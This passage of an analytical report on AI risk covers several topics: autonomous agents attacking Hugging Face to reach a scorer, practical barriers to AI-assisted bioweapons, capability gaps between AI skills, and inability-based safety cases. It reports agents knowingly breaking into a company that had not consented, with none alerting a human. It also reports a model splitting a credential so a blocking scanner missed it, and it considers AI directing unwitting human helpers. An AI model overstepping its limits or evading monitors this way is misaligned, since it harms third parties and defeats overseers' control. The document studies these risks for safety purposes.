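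That explanation fits the evidence well. Of 100 agents that joined at the attack's busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting to know more about the scorer or gain access to it. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people rather than from automatic checks. It also found that agents often recognised the attack was out of bounds but carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

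But an attack can cause harm without a grand motive, and weak containment only partly explains this one. The agents still had to find unknown flaws and break into a company that had not agreed to take part in any test. Cotra and the sceptic mainly disagree about what would happen if such agents had a reason to hide from people. These agents were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, so their failure to deceive humans is weak evidence about whether they could have.

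## How far does the need for physical work limit harm?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could keep trying for days because a failed attempt used little more than computation. Someone trying to build a biological weapon has to work with living things, equipment and other people, and a failed attempt can waste weeks. Persistence therefore helps less with this work, but how much less depends on the skill the work requires and on who is willing to do it.

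### Why experiments are hard to retry

Cells take days to grow no matter how hard anyone works, so a person who needs two weeks for each attempt can make only 26 attempts a year. Running many experiments in parallel would allow more, but it takes more space, materials and people, which makes the work easier to notice. In the earlier exposure formula, this raises the chance that a failure ends the whole project.

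Failures are also hard to diagnose, and an experimenter who can't tell which step failed has to repeat the whole procedure. If a procedure has five steps that each take three days and work half the time, completing it takes about 16 months on average, compared with one month for someone who can repeat only the failed step. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes this kind of diagnosis as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

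### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but find hard to write down or teach, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. Laboratory work involves a lot of it. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing under supervision. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts.

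Some of this knowledge is in the hands, and some is judgement that an expert could explain but seldom does. Some belongs to a team, whose members each know only part of the job. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people who find all this reassuring have lumped together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
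|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, estimated these times by judgement, not measurement. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to harm don't require such judgement. Olvera thinks the gap between having instructions and carrying them out is enormous. Both accounts agree that some laboratory skills take years to acquire, and differ mainly over whether an attacker would need them.

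### Money and persistence without the skill

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, determination and several years, but failed to make a working biological weapon. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent heavily on unconventional weapons. Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly from interviews with leading members, some of them on death row.

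According to Bleek's summary in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult's first effort produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to be poisonous. Mice exposed to it showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become sick. The cult sprayed it around the Tokyo area anyway, and apparently harmed nobody. It later tried a different biological weapon, then returned to its original plan, and failed both times.

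The cult was persistent but lacked judgement. Testing the liquid on mice was an easy check, but the cult ignored the result. Making more of the liquid could not help if it contained no poison. The authorities did not stop the attempts either, although the cult once dismantled its facilities because it feared a police raid. Neighbours later complained about a foul smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

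The head of the cult's biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig's view that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it in the subway attack. The need for physical work therefore stopped its biological weapons programme but not its chemical one.

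Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and thinks several later obstacles would have stopped it even if it had overcome the first. A patient AI adviser would probably have told the cult to trust the results of its tests on mice, though its leaders might not have listened.

Governments have had far more resources than Aum. For *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives. She concluded that state programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. In an earlier article, she attributed much of the difference between programmes to management, the organisation of work and the social environment. Secrecy made these problems worse because it kept people from sharing what they knew. She found the same constraints in South Africa's small programme and in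 Aum.

An AI system might ease this last problem. A secret programme can't easily consult outside experts, but it could consult a model running on its own computers without telling anyone. But the model could draw only on what people had written down or told it, and the knowledge that secrecy kept people from sharing was often unwritten.

### Testing novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI systems had become very good at answering questions about laboratory problems. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result did not show whether a beginner could use such answers in a laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies, such as the Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were small or short.

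Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger test for the non-profit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, with their safety filters off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

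Participants worked on five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus, and measuring genetic material. Staff gave them objectives but no instructions, and they chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry each task as often as time allowed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

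The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether people completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks. For 21 of those steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

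After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Its estimate for completing the three core tasks together was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the single-task estimate across three tasks would instead have given almost a threefold gain.

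The trial had only nine successes in total, so its main result rules out very little. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The pooled estimate makes an average gain of more than about 2.6 times per task unlikely for the models and users tested. But it is weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance, and it provides little evidence about unusually talented or determined novices. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

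The results partly support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But few people completed the DNA and virus tasks, and success was rarer than almost everyone had expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

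An AI system's persistence also doesn't make its user persistent. Twenty-five of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, although Active Site paid them by the hour. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show the hand movements.

### How much of the failure was bad advice?

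An analysis of the same trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND suggests that poor manual skill was only part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces of DNA to join, a choice made on a computer. Only 12 finished the assembly, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the physical lab work.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and a fourth colleague checked the participants' notebooks. Many people requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked. Counting only those people, the success rate at the bench was 41% instead of 21%. This may overstate how easy the bench work was, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands.

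The models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, who led the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice has no quick way to recognise such an answer and may discover the mistake only after days of work. This makes it worse than no answer, because it uses up one of a small number of attempts.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is good reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the trial. But nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with these models, and better answers may not improve lab work by as much.

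Novices may also fail to use a model's full capabilities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI greatly helped novices with biology tasks done entirely on a computer, and some outperformed experts. According to the Hindustan Times article, novices with AI scored 28% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 22% for experts. The latest models scored 55 to 61% without any human. The novices may have used different models, but the gap suggests that beginners who don't know what to ask miss much of the information a model could provide.

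Even a large improvement in laboratory skill might not raise the danger in proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would double their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This implies that they expect other bottlenecks to remain, though their estimate is an opinion about an event with very little data.

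### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide what protections its models need against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a weapon that nobody has made before.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, because it says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1. It judges that none of them reaches CB-2. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2025, when it introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, partly to have them ready before it was sure they were necessary. Participants in Active Site's trial could use Claude Opus 4 without its filters, but the trial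 was too small to rule out a significant effect on the most important outcome, so its results don't show that the precaution was a mistake.

Anthropic's reasons for its CB-2 conclusion all concern inventive judgement. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it had few good new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and a poor sense of how confident to be about technical matters. Opus 5.5 didn't improve on these weaknesses. It sometimes relied on the abstracts of scientific papers and misrepresented what the papers said, and it made errors that users without relevant expertise didn't notice. Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, beat Mythos 5.1 at predicting certain properties of genetic sequences but struggled to use the predictions to design new ones.

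Persistence is much more useful below the CB-2 threshold, where someone is copying a known result, than above it, where the weapon is new. A known result can be checked at each stage against a published description, so an AI adviser that keeps working on the problem can help find the mistake. A weapon that nobody has made has no published description, and someone has to choose which idea to spend months of laboratory time on before knowing whether it works.

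However, a model below CB-2 could still contribute to the worst outcomes, because a weapon doesn't have to be new to be catastrophic. Known diseases have killed millions of people. The thresholds differ in what help an attacker would need from a model, which is useful for choosing safeguards, but they don't separate lesser harms from greater ones.

Anthropic (2026) says it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May to track the danger better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The same article reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already give significant help to relevant attackers, so some current models might have crossed the old threshold.

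Whether a model has crossed the new line is largely a matter of expert opinion. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision rests mostly on the model's failures in tests run by people. An automatic test can score a predicted property, but there is no easy way to check for good strategic judgement. This holds back the models and also makes it hard to tell when they have improved.

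### Finding people to do the work

An AI system that can't do physical work could rely on a person to do it. The easiest case is a person who already wants to do harm and asks for help, as the CB-1 threshold assumes. This person needs no persuading, but willingness isn't enough, since the novices in the trial were also willing and most of them failed. An experienced laboratory worker would be much more useful to an attacker, but such people are much rarer.

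An AI system might instead persuade people who had no such intention. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is strong evidence that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say. But giving money is quick, legal and easy to justify. Helping to build a weapon takes weeks, during which the helper can have second thoughts, talk to a friend or call the police.

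Helpers may not need to know what they are helping with. Bleek notes that ordinary members of Aum probably worked in its weapons facilities without understanding their purpose, while about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out attacks and other crimes. An AI system could in principle keep helpers similarly unaware by hiring them for separate, ordinary-looking jobs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early examples of legitimate research in which AI directs the design of experiments and people carry them out, so the division of labour itself is realistic.

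Each additional helper might also report the project. If a project needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the jobs look so ordinary that each person's chance is 1%, it falls to 18%. But whoever divides the project into harmless-looking pieces must understand the whole, notice when a piece has gone wrong, and explain how to fix it without revealing the purpose. An AI system can therefore hire people to do the physical work only if it is better at planning and deception than it would otherwise need to be. No published experiment appears to test whether an AI system can direct people this way over a long laboratory project.

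### Automated laboratories and robots

Fewer people would see the work done in a laboratory run by machines. In AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents take a request in ordinary language, plan an experiment and operate the instruments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes how the system improved a method of making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

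People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. They also didn't test whether a novice could use the system to do anything dangerous.

Turner's main concern is that people can use such a laboratory without having expertise themselves. The builders' skill is already in the equipment and its settings. Aum's leaders lacked practical experience and could not have bought it in this form. But the laboratory's owner can decide whose requests to accept, which makes it easier to supervise than thousands of skilled individuals, provided that the owner checks the requests. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who questions whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

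Automation increases the number of experiments more than the speed of each one. If waiting for cells to grow takes 70% of an experiment's time, making the handling ten times faster shortens the experiment by only 27%. But if the machines can run a hundred experiments at once and detect which one has worked, persistence could matter almost as much in the laboratory as on a computer.

General-purpose robots could, in principle, take over the jobs that people did for AutoDNA, such as refilling supplies and repairing faults. These jobs are difficult for machines because they vary and because the laboratory's designers did not prepare every object for a robot to handle. METR reported a two-minute time horizon for making coffee, which suggests that ordinary physical tasks can be hard for machines, although the figure comes from a single 2025 model. Until robots can do such work reliably in unfamiliar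 places, a laboratory will still need people to notice and fix problems such as leaks.

### Harm without a laboratory

Some grave harms need no physical work by the AI system. A cyberattack can damage machinery, as Stuxnet did, because people have already connected the machinery to computers. An AI system could also advise a government that has its own soldiers, factories and laboratories. On this view, an AI system's weak physical abilities protect people only from attacks that require the system to do physical work itself.

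One reply is that these harms still depend on physical work done by others. People can refuse an order, switch off a machine or repair the damage. Ukraine's power came back within hours of the 2015 attack because engineers were there to restore it. This reply is convincing for many attacks on equipment, but less so when the damage is too widespread for the available repair crews. It fails where people willingly carry out what the system recommends.

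The physical limit is weakest for organisations that already have skilled staff and equipment. Novices lack practical skill, which models are poor at providing. An experienced team may lack only an idea, or the time to sort through many possible designs. GovAI warns that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. The team would still have to make a design work outside a computer, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even well-funded state programmes often failed to do this.

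## Are the gaps between abilities closing, and can safety rest on them?

An AI system's weakness at laboratory work protects people only while it lasts. A developer might reasonably treat such a weakness as a safeguard if abilities improve separately, because the system could then remain poor at one of them for years. If abilities all improve together, progress in software will soon bring progress in planning, judgement and physical work. The evidence so far suggests that abilities rise together but from very different levels, so a weak ability can become dangerous even while it falls further behind the strong ones.

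### Do abilities rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general factor, g, explained this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that g describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams.

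The usual method is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If n benchmarks are on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the first component accounts for a share

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

of the variation. Thirty unrelated benchmarks would give about 3%, while thirty with a correlation of 0.5 would give 52%.

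Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies this method to the data behind the organisation's capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its main weights were positive, so a model that did better on science questions also tended to do better at programming and mathematics. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, nearly as high as the 0.79 between those from the same category.

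These figures partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models of the same date, but both improve over the years. If the shared improvement has a standard deviation of 20 points, and scores among models of the same date have a standard deviation of 10, the correlation across all models is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8.

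Epoch AI also found a second component, just large enough that it might not be chance. It had high weights for office work and operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding video and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because several of Anthropic's Claude models had the highest scores on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had one of the lowest. At the time, a developer could apparently make a model good at steady work with tools without making it exceptional at advanced mathematics. OpenAI's long-running model has since combined the two abilities.

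Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks as perhaps stronger evidence.

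If the gaps between abilities depended on what developers chose to work on, an ability that no customer wanted would lag behind. This might hold back a few harmful skills, but many are close to useful ones. For example, companies pay for AI that can find and repair flaws in their software, and such a system has much of what an attacker needs.

Other researchers have found more than one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that omit some relevant abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that a single scale of difficulty no longer works when people are included in the comparison, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

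Correlation doesn't measure how far apart two abilities are. If a system's time horizon for one kind of work were always a hundredth of its horizon for another, the two would be perfectly correlated despite the hundredfold gap.

### The profile behind the average

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, examined levels instead of correlations. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapted tests designed for people, and gave each ability up to ten points:

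| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the gap between the best and worst abilities grew from 8 points to 10. The table can't show how far apart the four abilities in this report are, because it treats planning as only one part of on-the-spot reasoning and leaves out physical skills. It does show that the average can rise a lot while a particular weakness stays the same.

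Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a missing one. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text each time it works, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. The researchers consider such workarounds brittle. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation and can overload a model's attention, and they expected it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Nine months later, OpenAI described models whose actions may run for days or weeks, so that limit has proved less firm than it looked.

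*A Bad Definition of AGI* objects that GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory partly because the test forbids external tools. This is a strong objection when assessing harm, because an attacker can use a password whether the agent remembers it or finds it in a file. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used one another's notes in this way. A test without tools shows gaps in the model's own abilities, but the model has to be tested with tools to learn which of those gaps limit its users.

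Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects, conversely, that adding up the points lets strengths compensate too easily for weaknesses. Fourati uses the same type of formula as the production function described earlier and averages the results over a range from perfect substitution to an elasticity of 0.5. This method gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, compared with 58% on the simple average (a point above the published total).

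The exact figure depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which would make some of the averages zero, so Fourati replaces that score with one millionth. With an elasticity of one, GPT-5's average is then 16%, but using one thousandth would give about 31%.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that improves only at storing memories, from 0% to 30%. This adds three points to the simple average, but with an elasticity of one it raises the score from 16% to about 55%. Improving the weakest ability would greatly expand what the system could do on a task that required all ten abilities, but few harms require all ten. For example, a system can steal a company's data without processing audio, so a low score for auditory processing doesn't protect the company.

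### Time horizons in different kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driving software to compare progress across several kinds of work:

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
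| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind the leading group. This fits the rates in the table, because a fiftyfold difference is between five and six doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. If both keep that pace, the ratio between them will stay the same, but computer use will reach each level about two years after the leading group did. The gap between software and driving was widening quickly. Software horizons doubled every four months and the driving measure every 20, so the ratio between them grew about fivefold in a year.

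METR found no kind of work in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But for many benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some task lengths were estimates, and some horizons lay outside the range of task lengths tested. On questions about videos, length barely affected difficulty, so METR didn't use a horizon. It also had few examples of work with short horizons, where knowing whether AI catches up matters most.

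More recent measurements come mainly from computer security. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the Institute's estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's main series at the same 80% success rate.

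The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar study by Lyptus Research, which also tested ten security professionals for comparison. Lyptus found that models' 50% horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a horizon of about three hours. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on its own software tasks, which suggests that the model's horizon was about four times longer for software than for cyber tasks.

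That difference is only slightly larger than the effect of a bigger token budget. According to a summary of the research, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it was given 10 million tokens instead of 2 million on the tasks it had failed. Some of that gain may be luck, because only the failed tasks got a second attempt. Gaps between horizons mean little unless the token budgets are comparable.

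Comparing estimates from different tests can also make progress look faster than it is. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a horizon of six minutes for the best models in mid-2025, with a doubling time of about five months. Going from six minutes to three hours by February 2026 would require doubling every six or seven weeks, much faster than either study found. Peters gave the models one attempt per task and relied heavily on estimates of how long people take, so much of the apparent jump probably comes from differences between the tests.

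METR still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across work in general. An attacker who needs several kinds of work would be limited by the kind with the shortest horizon, unless someone or something else could do that part.

### What widens the gaps and what narrows them

Developers can most easily improve the abilities they can test cheaply. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good score. A program can score a million attempts at repairing software, but only experts can judge whether a research idea was worth six months' work. METR notes that nearly all benchmarks use tasks that cost little to run and score, which makes those tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. Comparisons of benchmarks mostly leave out the work that is hardest to score, so they may understate the gaps between abilities.

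Physical work also produces less data. A developer can run ten thousand copies of a programming task overnight, but ten thousand attempts at restocking a shelf would take many robots or a lot of time, and someone would have to reset the shelf after each attempt. Simulations help to the extent that they resemble real shelves. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the slow progress, because Tesla can collect data from its customers' cars, and its driving software still had the longest doubling time in METR's comparison.

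Some gaps may have small causes. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of the failures examined. If one fault causes most failures, fixing it could close much of a gap at once. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking was the whole problem, since models also did badly on a benchmark that describes web pages in text.

If improvements in one kind of work carried over to others, as Epoch AI's deep world implies, the gaps between abilities would narrow. Tools can also narrow them without any improvement in the model. A model that orders steps badly can run a classical planner, and one that clicks inaccurately may be able to send instructions directly to the program. These remedies work only if somebody has already built the tool.

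AI-assisted research could narrow or widen the gaps between abilities. In the study by Chen and colleagues described earlier, agents made rapid progress on problems that researchers could already measure. If AI speeds up research mainly where results are easy to score, it will first strengthen the abilities that are already ahead. It would help the lagging abilities later if it led to better tests or to methods that don't need tests. Epoch AI suggests that even in the contingent world, developers could keep improving almost everything, but only while they had the money to work on every ability.

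### How long is a training episode?

The length of training episodes might limit how far ahead AI systems can plan. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, made a related argument about AI systems' goals in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said developers might accidentally train AI to be deceptive, but they won't use year-long episodes and might use "a week or a month at most". By default, he expects a model to learn to seize opportunities for a high score within that period, which is very different from learning to pursue power over the world.

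Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google, and he treated this as a prediction that could fail. He granted that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and said he knew of no argument ruling it out.

OpenAI's statement that its models may act for days or weeks is weak evidence against him. It doesn't give the length of the training episodes, and a few weeks would be within his limit of a month. But if the episodes were much shorter, the models' persistence has already carried over to tasks longer than those they trained on, and other habits might carry over too.

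The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to satisfy a scorer within a few days, much as Shah would predict, and that goal was enough to lead hundreds of them to break into another company. A short-term goal may make a model less likely to attempt a takeover but do little to prevent smaller attacks.

A week is also a long time for an agent. If it works five times as fast as a person and never stops, it does 840 hours of human work in a week, or 21 working weeks. In a month, it would do more than a year and a half of work. Even if models never learned to plan beyond one training episode, they could learn to plan a project that would take a criminal most of a year.

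### When a growing gap stops protecting anyone

Suppose that a system has a horizon of 16 hours for ability A, which doubles every 4 months, and 30 minutes for ability B, which doubles every 8 months. If both trends continue, the system develops as follows:

| Months from now | Ability A | Ability B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 30 minutes | 32 |
| 12 | 128 hours | 1.4 hours | About 90 |
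| 24 | 1,024 hours | 4 hours | 256 |
| 40 | 16,384 hours | 16 hours | 1,024 |

The gap keeps growing, and after 40 months B is where A is today. If a certain harm requires four hours of each ability, it becomes possible after 24 months, when B reaches that level, because A already exceeds it. By then A is 256 times as strong as B, and someone who watched only the ratio would think the system was more lopsided than ever, and perhaps safer.

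What matters for risk is how far B is from the level that the harm requires. If the required level is N, B's present level is b and its doubling time is D, the time remaining is

D · log₂(N/b)

With these numbers it is 8 · log₂(4/0.5), or 24 months. A tool that did half of the difficult part would reduce the requirement to two hours and bring the date forward by 8 months. If B's real level were 3.4 times higher than estimated, about as much as the larger budget raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, only 10 months would remain.

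The formula assumes that B keeps improving at the same rate and that hours measure the requirement well. Both assumptions are doubtful for physical work, where a harm may depend on a particular skill rather than how long the job takes. But a developer who relies on B's weakness still needs some estimate of all three quantities, and can't get any of them from the gap between A and B.

### Inability arguments

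An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. It has three premises:

- every route to the harm requires some ability at a certain level;
- the system doesn't reach that level on any route;
- no person, tool or other AI system will supply what it lacks.

If all three are true, the system can't cause the harm, whatever its goals are and whoever uses it. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the system's propensity to cause harm, which is hard to test in a system that might behave differently when people are watching.

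A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Researchers have published templates for safety cases that rest on a system's inability to do harm. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, lists inability as one of four grounds for calling an AI system safe. The others are controls that would stop it, trustworthiness despite its ability to do harm, and the judgement of credible AI advisers. A 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues applies the inability argument to hacking. A developer breaks the claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities into narrower claims, until tests can support each one. Anthropic's conclusion that its models can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon has the same basic form.

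Weak testing can make the second premise look true when it isn't. AISI first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which never completed Cooling Tower, the second of AISI's two simulated attacks. A later version with the same name completed it in three of ten attempts. An inability argument based on the first result would have been wrong about the later version.

Token limits can have a similar effect. AISI caps most of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. AISI says that the cap understates what models can do, but someone quoting the results might leave this out.

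A system may also find a route that nobody listed. OpenAI describes a case in which an automatic scanner recognised a login credential in the work of the company's long-running model and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into pieces that the scanner didn't recognise and reassembled it when needed. A safety argument based on the scanner would have failed even though the scanner worked as intended. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

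The argument is hard to make because it has to cover every route to harm. A plan with many steps fails if any one of them is blocked. But a developer who is 90% sure of having ruled out each of five separate plans can be only 59% sure of having ruled out all five, if the judgements are independent. With ten plans, that falls to 35%.

Most inability arguments are about a model by itself, but other agents or people can supply the ability it lacks. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a technique that another agent had discovered. A person can supply judgement in a few minutes, and criminals can buy access to a company's network. Practical laboratory skill is harder to obtain, so the third premise is more credible for a novice trying to make a biological weapon than for a criminal trying to enter a network. It is least credible for a government that already employs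 the necessary experts.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cyber ratings show how quickly an inability argument can expire. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, includes two levels called High and Critical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced its first model with a High rating in February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. Tarre (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI's earlier models stayed at High. That rating implied that they couldn't find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

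On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule this out for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that decision the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

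The two ratings were just under seven months apart, but the inability argument lasted only six months. It failed once OpenAI could no longer rule out the ability, before the company confirmed it.

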